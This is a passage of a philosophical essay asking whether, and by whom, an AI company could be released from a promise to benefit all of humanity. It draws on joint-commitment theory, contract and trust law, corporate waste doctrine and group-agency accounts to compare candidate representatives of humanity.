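Independence is a more serious assumption. If everyone follows the same adviser, who has a one-in-a-billion chance of telling them all to refuse and otherwise tells them all to agree, the expected number of refusals is still 8.2, but it's almost certain that nobody refuses. Or there might be a 50 per cent chance that a scandal breaks before people answer. If it breaks, each person independently refuses with probability two in a billion, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number is again 8.2, but the chance of a unanimous release is just over 50 per cent. So we can learn little about the chance of a unanimous release from the expected number of refusals until we know how people's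 answers are connected.

In reality people influence each other, through governments, churches, newspapers and families. This could help the company, but it could also produce millions of refusals, for example if one government told its citizens to refuse. Some people will also refuse for their own reasons, because they misread the question, dislike companies or enjoy being difficult. Shared influences can make a unanimous release likely only if fewer than about one person in ten billion would refuse for such private reasons, which is hard to believe.

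The number of people also changes while the company is asking. The UN projects that the world's population will grow by 0.83 per cent in 2026, or about 69 million. If the promise extends to people born after the company made it, a company that took a year to collect everyone's answer would have at least that many people left to ask.

### People who can't answer

Many people, such as babies, cannot say whether they would release the promisor. *How many children under 5 worldwide* (Liu, 2024) compiles UN estimates of 647 million children under five and 2.0 billion under 15 in 2024. If babies hold claims and nobody can waive those claims for them, a complete release is impossible, even if every adult agrees.

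One way to avoid the problem is to deny that babies hold claims. Scanlon's account would exclude them because they have never heard of the promise, but it excludes most adults for the same reason. An account that includes those adults, such as Liberto's, will probably have to include babies too.

It seems that a parent or guardian can sometimes waive a child's claim. Suppose the company promised Karl's baby daughter a well of her own, and now offers her a piped supply instead, which is cleaner and costs her nothing. Karl can surely accept for her. But if the company offers Karl £1,000 for himself, he should not give up her water for it. Guardians have authority over a child's affairs for the child's sake, and a guardian who sells a claim for his own profit misuses that authority.

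This restricts guardians more than it may seem to. An adult can release a company out of generosity or indifference, but a guardian can't be generous with a child's property. Giving up a claim leaves the child with less, so she must get something in return, such as a better substitute or escape from harm that keeping the promise would do her. It is hard to see what a child would gain from releasing a company from a promise to prevent a catastrophe. She might gain from releasing it from a promise to go slowly, if going faster would bring a medicine she needs. A rule against accepting any risk on a child's behalf would be too strict, since parents accept such risks whenever they put their children in a car.

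If a decision can wait, it should usually be left for the child to make later. Older children can already decide some things for themselves. A twelve-year-old can release a friend from a promise to lend her a bicycle, though perhaps not a company from a promise to keep her safe. Unlike a baby, an adult with advanced dementia may have held firm views about the matter for fifty years, and her guardian should give them weight. Someone who is briefly unconscious doesn't need a guardian to decide for her if the company can ask her next week.

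### Silence, ignorance and pressure

Most people who never release the company will be people it never asked. It cannot obtain their release by publishing a notice that it will treat anyone who does not object within 90 days as having agreed. Suppose Ruth has promised Tom a lift and messages him on Thursday night, "Unless I hear from you by eight, I'll assume you don't need the lift." If Tom's phone is off, she still has to drive him. Otherwise people could escape any promise by sending a message that nobody reads.

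Silence can release someone from a promise in the right circumstances. If Tom and Ruth had agreed the week before that he would confirm by eight or make his own way, his silence would release her. He would have known the question, known how she would take his silence, and been able to object easily. Very few people would meet those conditions for a notice on a company's website, and a person with no internet connection would meet none of them.

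Darwall thinks a person can acquire a claim from a promise just by not refusing it. It doesn't follow that a person can lose a claim by not protesting. Somebody who gains a claim without noticing is no worse off and can give it up later, but a claim lost that way can't be recovered unless the promisor agrees.

The promisee also has to understand, at least roughly, what she is giving up. Tom can release Ruth without knowing how reliable his sister's car is. But if Ruth knows that the car broke down an hour ago and keeps quiet, his release is worth very little. Similarly, a company that asked for release while hiding a worrying test result could not rely on the answers. If the company doesn't know how dangerous its technology is, people can still release it, provided it has told them that it doesn't know.

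A release covers only what the promisee agreed to. International law has a similar rule for governments in the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). If a state validly consents to another state's act, the act is not wrongful towards the consenting state, as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. The commentary on the articles mentions passage through a country's airspace. If France lets a foreign plane cross its airspace, the pilot still needs Spain's permission to cross Spain, and does not have France's permission to land. Similarly, a villager who lets the company cut off her water for repairs in June has not agreed to do without it in December.

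Pressure can also invalidate a release. The company may offer Ida £500 for hers, which she can accept or refuse, but it can't threaten to cut off her electricity, which it also owes her, until she signs. Her neighbours can argue with her and even call her selfish, but a release she signs because they threatened to burn her barn doesn't count, even if the company had nothing to do with the threat. The difficult cases are in between. If Ida is so poor that she can't sensibly refuse £500, some people would say she isn't free to choose. Others would reply that forbidding her to accept would leave her poorer still. It seems relevant whether the company helped to make her poor.

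### Does everyone have a veto?

Many people will find a promise owed to each person separately absurd, because one stubborn person anywhere in the world could apparently stop a technology that everyone else wants. Any rule with that result would favour whoever likes things as they are.

Ida's refusal holds the company to its promise, which may not stop the project. If the company promised that its work would benefit everyone, it can go ahead and make sure the work benefits Ida. She can block the project only if the company can't carry it out without breaking its promise to her, and even then, the company chose to make that promise to everyone. If it had promised only to try, she could hold it to much less.

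Still, some worthwhile projects will break the promise. Suppose the company promised each villager never to open the upper gate of the dam, because the water would run across Ida's field. After a week of rain, the dam is close to bursting. Opening the gate will save the village but ruin Ida's crop. Ninety-nine villagers release the company from the promise, and Ida refuses. The company should open the gate anyway, because a hundred lives, including Ida's own, outweigh her claim to a dry field.

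The company still owes her a good deal after overriding her claim. If there's time, it should give her its reasons beforehand and listen to her reply, since she may know of an old channel that would carry the water away. It should shut the gate again when the danger has passed, because the promise is still in force, and it should pay her for the crop. A neighbour whose garden the water also ruined had released the company from its promise to him, so if it owes him anything, it must be for some other reason.

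It is less clear whether the company owes Ida an apology, because it is odd to apologise for doing the right thing. But Ida can agree that the company was right to open the gate and still mind that it broke its promise to her. An apology would at least recognise that she had a claim. If the dam was failing because the company had built it badly, the company has much more to apologise for, and it can't fairly use an emergency it caused as its whole excuse.

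Meier notes that even when an obligation is indivisible, damages for breaking it are usually divided among the creditors. If the company let the village flood, each villager who hadn't released it from its promise could claim her own share. But a promise to pay for the damage can't justify risking a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to compensate.

The reply that promises can be overridden may seem to allow too much, because if a company may break its promise to Ida whenever others gain more than she loses, it has promised her hardly anything. The Court of Appeals rejected that standard in Sahlem's case, refusing to let a builder knowingly break a covenant merely because the builder had more to lose than the neighbour. It allowed exceptions, such as when a neighbourhood has changed so much that the covenant no longer serves its purpose, or when demolishing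 a finished building put up in good faith would do shockingly disproportionate harm. The church had known about the covenant before it bought the land, and had dug only a few spadefuls of earth.

Past Paper Hero's *Rick v. West* describes a harder case from 1962, in which a homeowner refused to release a covenant that blocked a community hospital on 15 acres nearby. The landowners asked the court to allow the hospital, even if they had to pay her damages. LexPlug's *Rick v. West* reports that the covenant remained enforceable. The decision is easier to accept because the town could presumably have put its hospital somewhere else.

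An AI company that wanted to break its promise because its technology would do a lot of good would be in the position of the hospital. If it had to break the promise to prevent a disaster, it would be closer to the people at the dam. But the two cases can be hard to tell apart when the good is very large, because people can die for lack of a cure just as they can die in a flood. If the promise is owed to each person separately, a small net gain isn't enough to justify breaking it, but that doesn't settle how much must be at stake.

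### Hold-outs and very small claims

Sahlem wanted peace and quiet, but other people would want money. Suppose a complete release is worth £1,000 to the company, and each of 100 villagers loses £1 by giving up her claim. A deal could leave everyone better off. But if the company buys 99 releases at £1 each, the last villager can ask for almost £1,000, because the company has already spent the £99 and the releases it bought are worthless without hers. Every villager can see this and would like to sign last, so perhaps nobody signs.

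Buying a release from 8.2 billion people would be even harder. If the release is worth $1 trillion to a company, the company would lose money by paying more than about $122 per person on average. It could offer everyone the same amount, to be paid only if everyone signs, so that no one would gain by signing last. This would reduce the temptation to hold out, though anyone could still refuse.

Wanting money doesn't cancel a claim. It would be rather shabby of Tom to refuse to release Ruth unless she gives him £20, but she would still owe him the lift. Wanting money may, however, make a claim easier to override. A villager who would sign for £50 has more or less admitted that money can make up for what she would lose, whereas Sahlem gave no sign that it could. The Court of Appeals also left room to refuse an injunction to an owner whose stand is "unconscionable or oppressive". But a company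 in a hurry will tend to see every refusal as a hold-out. The church complained that Sahlem was hindering "an institution attempting to do humanitarian work".

A claim may be worth enforcing even if it is very small. If a company promised everyone in the world a dollar and didn't pay, many people would never notice. Yet the unpaid dollars would come to $8.2 billion, and any argument for ignoring one of them would apply to all of them. The Court of Appeals was willing to enforce a covenant even where the money damage was "unsubstantial or even none". H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that a promise gives the promisee a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over some specific matter. If so, a dollar doesn't measure all that Ida loses when the company ignores her claim, because she also loses her say in the matter.

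The size of the loss does affect how easily other reasons can outweigh the claim. If it would cost $500 to deliver one dollar to a remote island, the company could reasonably keep the dollar until its owner can collect it. When a promise can only be kept for everyone at once, the last claimant usually has a great deal at stake, since a global catastrophe would kill her too. But a man with a week to live might refuse to release a company from its promise to prevent a disaster that could not happen for fifty years. He has a claim if the company promised him that it would protect humanity, even though he has nothing to lose. If everyone else had freely released the company, it would be hard to argue that his refusal alone should hold it to the promise, but it would still owe him an explanation before he died.

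## A promise owed to everyone jointly

Suppose the company holds an open meeting instead of going door to door, and promises the hundred villagers £10,000 between them. This is a joint promise, so the villagers share one claim, and no council or village fund holds it for them.

If the company had promised each villager £100 separately, the total would be the same, but Karl could release the company from paying his £100. Under the joint promise he has no share to give up, because the company promised the money to all hundred villagers together and left them to decide how to use it. They might split it equally or spend it all on the church roof. If Karl tells the company that he wants nothing, it still owes the villagers £10,000, and he is still one of the people it owes.

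So Karl can't release part of the claim, but the rules differ on whether he can release all of it. On Margaret Gilbert's account he can't, because everyone who holds a joint claim has to agree to end it. English and American courts, however, long held that any one joint promisee could release the promisor on behalf of the rest. The table shows what the company still owes under each rule.

| Villagers who have agreed to release the company | £100 promised to each separately | £10,000 promised jointly, if all must agree | £10,000 promised jointly, if any one can release |
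|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 1 | £9,900 | £10,000 | Nothing |
| 99 | £100 | £10,000 | Nothing |
| 100 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Even when the company promises something indivisible, such as a dam, it matters whether each villager holds a separate claim. If each does, then after 99 releases the company would wrong only Ida by abandoning the dam. If the claim is joint and everyone must agree to release the company, the first 99 signatures change nothing until Ida signs. The 99 still hold the claim with her, and presumably they can change their minds before then. If the company abandons the dam without her signature, it breaks its promise to all hundred villagers, although the 99 who signed are in a poor position to complain.

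### How Gilbert thinks people bind themselves together

Gilbert has been developing her account of joint commitment for more than three decades. In the basic case, each person must openly express that they are ready to be committed together with the others. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) gives the example of Bob asking Lily, "Shall we dance?" and Lily saying yes. Their readiness must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that each knows that both have expressed it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. These conditions are enough to commit Bob and Lily as one to dancing together. Each then owes it to the other to do their part, and each can demand that the other do theirs or complain if the other walks off.

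Gilbert argues that no party to a joint commitment can cancel it alone, and compares it with a personal decision. In the example, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly sets off in the other direction. She has made a mistake, because her decision still stood, but she could have changed her mind at any time because she had made the decision alone. Since it takes two or more people to make a joint commitment, Gilbert concludes that they can only undo it together.

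Gilbert also appeals to how people react when somebody leaves early. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, José and Marta are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. But when Patty bumps into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they stroll along chatting, she can stop whenever she likes, because both understand that they are walking together only as long as it suits them both. So people can set up a joint commitment that one of them can end. The villagers, for example, could have agreed at the meeting that Ida would decide for everyone. Without such an understanding, Gilbert's rule requires everyone to agree to end the commitment.

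Gilbert considers promises joint commitments, so the company and the hundred villagers are all parties, and all 101 must agree to end the promise. The company will readily agree. Karl can decide not to press for the money, but Gilbert holds that someone who chooses not to enforce a right of this kind still has it as long as the joint commitment lasts.

The comparison with Sophia isn't conclusive. It takes two people to marry, but in many countries either can get a divorce without the other's consent. If people had to make something together, that is a reason to think they must end it together, but we would need to know more about why they made it and what would happen to the others if one of them could end it alone.

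### Do people share Gilbert's intuitions?

Gilbert's argument relies on us reacting to José as she does, and several experiments suggest that many people don't. In *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (2022), Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar found that people did not associate acting together with a duty to ask permission before leaving, though they did think that a person should tell the others. The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that the experimenters had asked whether someone would "have to" seek permission, which sounds stricter than "should".

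Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, repeated the experiment with the word "should". They gave each of 101 people one of two stories and asked them to rate, from 0 to 6, whether a character should seek permission. The average rating was 0.89 when the characters were acting together in only a minimal way and 3.42 when they had made a promise. The second figure is more relevant here because we are assuming that the company has made a promise, but it is only a little above the middle of the scale. Both stories are also about someone leaving a shared activity, whereas Karl wants to release the company from a promise it made to him and 99 other people.

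Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested one of Gilbert's own examples. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but each secretly decides on the way to go only halfway. They meet Pam, and Olive tells her, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Gilbert thinks this is true, because neither hiker can drop the joint intention alone. Michael Bratman, her best-known opponent, replies that the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind. Participants rated their agreement that Olive's statement was accurate on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.56 when neither hiker had given up, and 2.43 when both secretly had. It was 2.86 in a version where Olive had never planned anything with Ned and had just run into him on the path.

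The results were more mixed when the experimenters changed the story to a tennis match in which both players privately decide to stop early. People were about as willing as before to accept the statement "We are playing a 5-set match", but they saw less of a commitment to finish. Michael and Butterfill think it would be premature to reject Gilbert's view. They note that in their stories both people gave up, so it could still be true that one person can't end a joint commitment while the other wants to continue.

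These results probably don't tell us much about promises. If Tom secretly stops wanting the lift, Ruth still has to drive him until he tells her. Similarly, if all hundred villagers have privately lost interest in the dam but nobody has said so, they have not released the company from its promise.

Other critics doubt that joint commitment explains anything. In *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's book of the same name, Miller asks why two people should become committed by saying they are ready to be. He imagines two strangers in neighbouring locked hotel rooms, with a machine in the wall that will give each a chocolate bar if both insert their keys. They can't communicate, but each knows what the other wants, so they both insert their keys. Miller counts this as acting together without joint commitment. When people have made an agreement, he thinks their rights obviously come from the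 agreement itself, so joint commitment seems superfluous. If he is right, whether one villager can release the company depends on what the company and the villagers agreed at the meeting.

A joint commitment can also end without everyone's consent. In an example from Andersen and Andersen's *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, three friends agree to cook lasagne at Brian's house, but a violent storm makes the roads dangerous and the other two stay at home. Brian can't justifiably rebuke them, and he can't cook together with them if they aren't there. Andersen and Andersen say that the friends' failure to come has dissolved the commitment, though nobody has rescinded it. This is closer to override than to release. It would help a company that could no longer reasonably keep its promise, but not one that had merely found something more profitable to do.

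We can defend a rule of unanimity for joint claims without Gilbert's theory. Karl has no share of his own to release, and it seems he can't release the whole claim, because it also belongs to 99 other people. This argument is stronger than the one about walking to the bank, because José withdraws only his own company when he goes home, while Karl would be giving away something that is also Ida's. The experiments don't undermine it, but it assumes that the other villagers haven't given Karl the power to act for them.

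### Billions of people who never answered

OpenAI published its mission to the world, and almost nobody replied. Gilbert says her account can cover people who don't know each other, or even know of each other as individuals. According to a review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, people can also express their readiness through what they do, in one act or over time, if the context makes their meaning clear.

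This might work for the citizens of a country, who vote and pay taxes. It is much harder to find anything most of humanity has done to show that it is ready to hold a promise from an AI company. Millions of people have signed up for ChatGPT, but probably because they wanted help with homework or emails. Common knowledge is missing too, since even people who have read the mission have good reason to think that most others haven't.

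Gilbert allows that a joint commitment can arise indirectly. For example, if Jane tells her husband that he can decide where they go, and he agrees, his decision commits them both. Somebody could in principle accept a promise for all of humanity in this way, but everyone would first have to agree to let that person decide, which raises the same difficulty again.

On Gilbert's account, then, a company can make a joint promise only to people who respond to it. If the founders gather 300 engineers and promise them that the company's work will benefit all of humanity, and the engineers openly accept, the engineers hold a joint claim. They can release the company from the promise if all 300 later agree. Everyone else is a beneficiary with no say in that decision. That would be worrying, because a company can pressure its own staff, and the engineers may own shares that would rise in value if the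 promise ended.

On some other accounts, such as Raz's, an addressee need not reply. The company could then make a joint promise to humanity by addressing everyone together and showing that it intends to be bound to them jointly. But this weakens Gilbert's reason for requiring everyone to agree to end the promise. She thinks the parties must undo the commitment together because they made it together, and here the company made it alone. The argument that Karl can't give away what also belongs to Ida would still apply.

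### When one person could release for all

At common law, one of several joint promisees could release the debtor without asking the others, and the release bound them all. Clark states this rule in *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, an older American textbook, as does Wharton in *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts*.

Williston explains that the law treated joint promisees as a unit, an idea that came from the joint ownership of land. Courts presumed that each promisee was the agent of the others and could collect a payment on their behalf, although the law could conceivably have required all of them to be present. If two sisters run a bakery and a café owes them £200, the café's owner can pay either sister without asking how they divide the takings.

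But if one sister collects the debt, she has £200 that she can share with the other, whereas if she forgives it, there is nothing to share. She may have a good reason to forgive it, such as keeping a valuable customer, and her sister would trust her to judge. Or she may be doing the café's owner a favour because he is her boyfriend. The common-law rule treated both cases alike, but courts of equity, which could grant relief where the common law was too rigid, sometimes distinguished them. In another treatise, *The Law Of Contracts*, Page writes that equity would set a release aside if one promisee gave it in collusion with the promisor to defraud the others.

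The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential 1981 summary of American contract law, keeps the old rule but gives the other promisees more protection. Any joint promisee can still release the promisor, unless an agreement limits that power. But if doing so would violate a duty to her co-promisees, they can ask a court to forbid it. If she has already done it, they can have the release undone as far as needed to protect their own interest. The exception is for a promisor who gave something of value or changed its position in good faith, with no reason to know that she was wronging the others. The café's owner might be able to rely on that exception, but the boyfriend couldn't.

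The rule suits partners because they have chosen each other. Each knows roughly what the others would want, shares the profits from keeping customers happy, and can sue or leave a partner who gives too much away. Partners can also tell customers in advance that all of them must sign. None of this is true of eight billion strangers, so no one can sensibly presume that a woman in Peru has made a man in Norway her agent.

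If any one person could release a company from its promise on behalf of humanity, the promise would hardly bind the company, which would need to find only one willing person and could use its own chief executive. Even if each of 8.2 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the probability that at least one would agree would be about 99.97 per cent.

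Under the old law, Wharton writes, when a joint promisee died only the survivors could sue, and when the last survivor died the right passed to his personal representatives. If a company made a joint promise in 2026 to everyone then alive, people born later would not be included unless the promise provided for them. Sometime in the twenty-second century, the last survivor would hold the whole claim and could release the company alone. After her death, that decision would pass to her personal representatives. For a joint promise to humanity to last, the company therefore has to include people as they are born, which means that the group whose agreement it needs will never be complete.

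### Ending a trust

English law requires everyone's agreement in some cases, and the best-known example concerns trusts. In a trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of others. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will had left stock in trust for Daniel Vautier and directed the trustees to let the income build up until he was 25. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for the whole fund. The court gave it to him because nobody else had an interest in the property.

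Later courts extended the rule to trusts with several beneficiaries. If all of them are adults of sound mind and together are entitled to everything in the trust, they can agree to end it, even against the wishes of the trustee or the person who set it up. This protects the beneficiaries as a group from being bound by someone who may have died long ago. But they can't end the trust if any one of them refuses, which protects each beneficiary from the others.

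Children can't agree to end a trust, and many family trusts also provide for people who haven't been born. The Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets an English court consent on their behalf to changing or ending the trust, but normally only if they would benefit. Benefit can include more than money. In *Re Weston's Settlements*, the Court of Appeal refused to approve a plan to move two family trusts to Jersey, which would have saved a great deal of tax, partly because it thought the children would be better off growing up in England.

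The Act does not let a court consent for a competent adult who already has an interest, however small. In *Knocker v Youle* (1986), a family wanted to change a trust under which many cousins would receive something only if several unlikely things happened. Asking them all was impractical, but the judge held that he could not consent for them.

Much of this fits a moral promise. If everyone who holds a joint claim is able to decide and freely agrees to release it, it is hard to see who else could object, and a company's founders have no more right to insist than the man who wrote the will. The condition that a court may consent for a child only if she benefits is close to the limit on guardians who hold a child's separate claim. But the Act relies on a court with authority over the family, and no court has authority to consent for all the world's children, let alone everyone who will be born.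 The beneficiaries of a trust also usually end it to divide the money, so each gets something for agreeing, whereas people who release a company from a promise to prevent a catastrophe may get nothing.

### Giving away a company's money

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, stockholders settle most questions by majority vote, but they can ratify waste only unanimously. Waste is a transaction in which the company gives up its property for so little that no reasonable person would think the exchange fair. If a board sold a £10 million factory to the chairman's nephew for £1, and holders of 99 per cent of the shares ratified the sale, the remaining stockholders could still challenge it.

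Chancellor William Allen explained in *Lewis v. Vogelstein* (1997) that the rule exists because waste amounts to a gift of the company's property, and no one should have to make a gift against their will. Another Delaware judge, Leo Strine, doubted in *Harbor Finance Partners v. Huizenga* (1999) that the rule does much good. If most stockholders are well informed, have no personal interest in the deal and vote for it, he reasoned, it is hard to argue that no reasonable person could have accepted it.

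Allen's reason carries over quite well to a company that asks people to release it from a joint promise and offers nothing in return. Ninety-nine villagers may be generous with what is theirs, but not with Ida's claim to a dam. If the company instead offers the village a better flood wall in exchange for the dam, the rule about waste gives Ida no veto as long as the trade is fair. Whether a majority could accept the trade for her is a separate question.

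The comparison is imperfect because the factory belongs to the company, a body with its own board, whereas a joint claim belongs directly to the people who hold it. This difference seems to strengthen the case for unanimity. Stockholders also know when they buy shares that a majority will decide most things, and they can usually sell if they dislike the result. Ida never agreed to let the other villagers vote on her claim, and she has no shares to sell.

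## A promise owed to humanity as one body

Suppose a businessman promises a university £5 million for a new library, and his firm then runs into financial trouble. The university's governing council can release him from the promise. The students can't do so, even if they all sign a petition, because he made the promise to the university and its rules don't let students speak for it. Nor can any student veto the council's decision to release him, although the students are the ones who need the library.

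The university's claim also outlasts the people in it. Within five or six years nearly all the students will have left, but he will still owe the same university a library. A joint promise loses its holders as they die, and gains new ones only if it also covers people born later. If humanity can hold a promise as a university does, births and deaths don't change who holds it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the philosopher Peter Jones marks this difference with two pronouns. A right that individuals hold together is "their" right, and it rests on the moral standing of those individuals. For a right to be "its" right, held by the group as an entity, the group itself must have moral standing.

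An example in the same entry suggests that a benefit can reach everyone at once without being owed to a body. In a city with dangerous traffic, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways isn't enough to oblige the authorities to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be. The pedestrians would then have a right together, although they have no committee and no rules. *Group rights and shared interests* remarks that accounts of this sort treat stamp collectors and nations alike, as individuals united only by a shared interest. People could therefore hold a joint claim to protection from a catastrophe without humanity being a body.

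### What makes a group a body

The philosopher Peter French contrasts the people at a bus stop with organisations such as the Red Cross. When somebody joins the queue, it becomes a different collection of people, but the Red Cross remains the same organisation when a nurse leaves. French attributes this to the organisation's internal structure of offices, rules and ways of making decisions, which humanity as a whole lacks.

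Formal organisation may not be necessary, though. People commonly think of the Kurds as one enduring nation without a state, and they thought the same of the Poles during the long periods when Poland was not independent. Humanity might last in this way too, since we talk about what it learned in the Middle Ages even though everyone who lived then is dead.

But a group can last for centuries without being able to decide anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what a group needs in order to be an agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their conditions:

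- It can form beliefs about the world.
- It has desires or goals that move it to act.
- It can process these beliefs and desires and act on them, with at least a minimum of rationality, and in particular of consistency.

List and Pettit think that states, churches and companies can meet these conditions. Humanity comes closest on a few subjects where governments have built institutions, such as the climate. Governments approve the summaries of the main scientific reports line by line, which is something like forming a belief. They also adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, which is something like having a desire. But humanity lacks the ability to act on that goal, because nobody can change course on its behalf when countries fall short, and a government can leave the agreement, as the United States has done twice. Humanity doesn't have even a belief or a goal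 about whether to hold an AI company to its mission.

We can't make up for this by adding together what individuals think. List and Pettit showed that majority opinions can be inconsistent even when each person's opinions are consistent. Suppose three villagers are considering whether to replace the dam.

| | Is the dam unsafe? | Should the village replace an unsafe dam? | Should the village replace this dam because it is unsafe? |
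|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karl | Yes | No | No |
| Nora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each villager's answers are consistent, yet most villagers believe the dam is unsafe, most believe unsafe dams should be removed, and most oppose removing this one. A council can deal with this, for example by voting only on the first two questions and accepting what follows from the results, but an opinion poll can't. So we could learn a lot about eight billion people by surveying them, but the survey wouldn't give humanity a view of its own.

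List and Pettit require more before they count a group as a person who can hold rights. The group must be able to take part in a system of obligations by making commitments and honouring them, as a university does when it signs a lease. Humanity has never signed an agreement, and it is hard to say who would have to pay if it owed someone money.

### Could there be a global demos?

Humanity could perhaps become an agent of the right kind. Political theorists approach this by asking whether there could be a global demos, a people able to govern itself democratically. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) argue in *Can there be a global demos?* that there could. They think earlier writers focused too much on who belongs to a demos and too little on what it has to be able to do. In their view, a collection of people is a demos if it has a suitable criterion of membership and can be organised democratically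 to function as an agent in the way a state does.

There are two main views about who belongs to a demos. The first includes everyone whom a decision may affect. Decisions about London affect Londoners, and decisions about a single university project affect far fewer people, so different issues can have different demoi. A decision about AGI would then need a demos of more or less everyone. The second view bases membership on a shared identity. Will Kymlicka argues that exposure to the same forces doesn't make people a community of fate unless they care about one another's fate and want to share it. Robert Goodin answers that whom we happen to feel attached to is morally arbitrary.

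Kymlicka's point is close to the best-known objection to proposals for global democracy, that the world has no demos and so cannot have a democracy. People who lose a vote at home usually accept it because they trust their fellow citizens to some extent, but they probably would not accept losing to strangers on other continents. Some sceptics add that weak global institutions give people no reason to identify with one another, and that without this identification the institutions stay weak. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, distinguishes four versions of the objection, each with its own idea of a demos, and finds none of them decisive.

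The reply seems strongest against a world government that taxes people and sends them to war. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi asks whether a democratic world state of that sort is feasible or even desirable. A body whose only job was to hold one company to one promise would demand much less from its members. But if it could also release the company from the promise, outvoted members might have to live with a danger they had opposed, and they would need a good deal of trust in everyone else.

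Even if List and Koenig-Archibugi are right, they describe only a capacity to be organised. A hundred villagers who could elect a council but never have cannot yet use one to release anyone from a promise.

### Being owed something without being able to release it

Whether humanity can hold a claim and whether it can give one up are separate questions, and the answers may differ. There is a fairly simple argument that they do:

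1. A group can be owed something if it has interests that a promise can serve, even if it can't act.
2. Releasing a promisor is an act.
3. A group can act only through someone with authority to act for it.
4. At present nobody has authority to act for humanity.
5. So humanity may be owed a promise, but it cannot release the promisor until somebody gains that authority.

The first premise is the one philosophers dispute. Will theorists of rights, such as Adina Preda, think a group can have rights only if it is organised and has a way of making decisions. Interest theorists can extend rights to more groups. Keith Graham points out that a group can flourish, or suffer injustice, without being able to act. Jan Narveson rejects both views because he thinks only individuals can literally decide or value anything.

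It seems a promise can be owed to someone who can't yet release the promisor, such as an infant with no guardian. Suppose a girl's parents die soon after her birth, and a neighbour promises her that he will look after her parents' fishing boat until she is 18. A year later he wants to sell it. She can't release him, and the rest of the street can't do it for her by taking a vote. Yet it would be strange to conclude that he owes her nothing. The lack of a guardian only makes his promise harder to escape, since he can ask a court to appoint one or wait until she is old enough to decide.

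Suppose Karl promises the village chess club a new set of boards, and the club then votes to dissolve and its treasurer closes the account. If the club's rules transfer its property to another club, perhaps Karl now owes the boards to that club. Otherwise he seems to owe them to nobody, though some of the former members may be disappointed. Unlike the girl, who exists whether or not she has a guardian, the club existed only through its rules and officers.

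Humanity looks more like the girl, because eight billion people would still be there if we took away every institution. A sceptic could reply that these are just people, like the former members of the club, and not a single body that the company could owe anything to. But if the sceptic is right, the company must owe any promise it does owe to those people jointly or severally, and then no representative of humanity could release it either, unless each of them had authorised the release. So the company gains little by denying that humanity is a body.

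The comparison with the girl fails in one respect, because she will grow up, whereas humanity may never organise itself. The promise might then bind the company for as long as humanity exists, but the company chose to address humanity and could have set an end date. It can still argue that stronger reasons override the promise.

A more serious difficulty is how the company could have made such a promise. A university has officers who can accept or refuse an offer on its behalf, but humanity has none. On accounts that require the promisee to accept, such as Gilbert's, no promise to humanity as one body has therefore been made. Darwall requires only that the promisee not refuse, and humanity has not refused, but that condition seems too easy to satisfy when the promisee couldn't have refused anything. This reading of the mission needs an account such as Raz's, which requires no reply, though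 even Raz requires the promisor to communicate with an addressee.

### What a representative needs

The university example suggests that a person or institution would need authorisation to release the company on humanity's behalf. The university's porter works there and may love the place, but he can't release the businessman, because nobody has authorised him to. Similarly, a philosopher who has thought about humanity's interests all her life has no authority to speak for humanity.

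Authority to speak for a body may cover some acts and not others. The university also employs a credit controller, who writes to donors when their payments are late. She can demand the £5 million, but she can't release the businessman from his promise. Similarly, a representative of humanity would need a mandate to give up its claims before releasing anyone from a promise, and a mandate to enforce those claims doesn't imply one.

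A council member who owns shares in the businessman's firm has a conflict of interest and should leave the room when the council discusses his promise. The council should also be accountable, which means it must explain its decision to someone who can replace its members if the explanation is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* describes how national democracies typically rely on competitive elections. Elections help with both authorisation and accountability, but there are none for a representative of humanity, and whether a worldwide vote could authorise one is a separate question.

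Failing one of these four requirements can mean either that there was no release or that there was one that can be undone. If the porter tells the businessman not to bother paying, the businessman is still bound by his promise. If the council releases him and it turns out that the shareholder voted, he has been released, but the university has good grounds for undoing it. Being able to undo the release may be enough when the promise is about a library. But if a company used its release to take a risk with everyone's lives, there might be nobody left to undo it, so a representative of humanity should meet all four requirements before it decides.

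### Four candidates and an attorney general

None of the obvious candidates meets all four at present.

| | Authorised to speak for humanity? | Accountable to humanity? | Free of conflicts of interest? | Able to give up its claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Partly, through governments | Weakly | Partly | No |
| All governments together | Partly | Only where people can vote them out | Often not | For their own citizens, sometimes |
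| Citizens' assembly | Not by the lottery alone | No | Yes, if well run | Only if someone with the power grants it |
| The company's board | No | No | No | No |
| A state attorney general | By one state's law | To one state's voters | Partly | No |

The UN General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Governments choose the delegates, and in many countries the people have no real way to replace the government. The UN Charter mostly gives the Assembly power to discuss and recommend, and its resolutions generally don't bind even the states that vote for them. It would be odd if these resolutions could take a claim away from every person on Earth. The Assembly is better placed to ask a company to keep its promise than to give up that claim, since anyone may ask.

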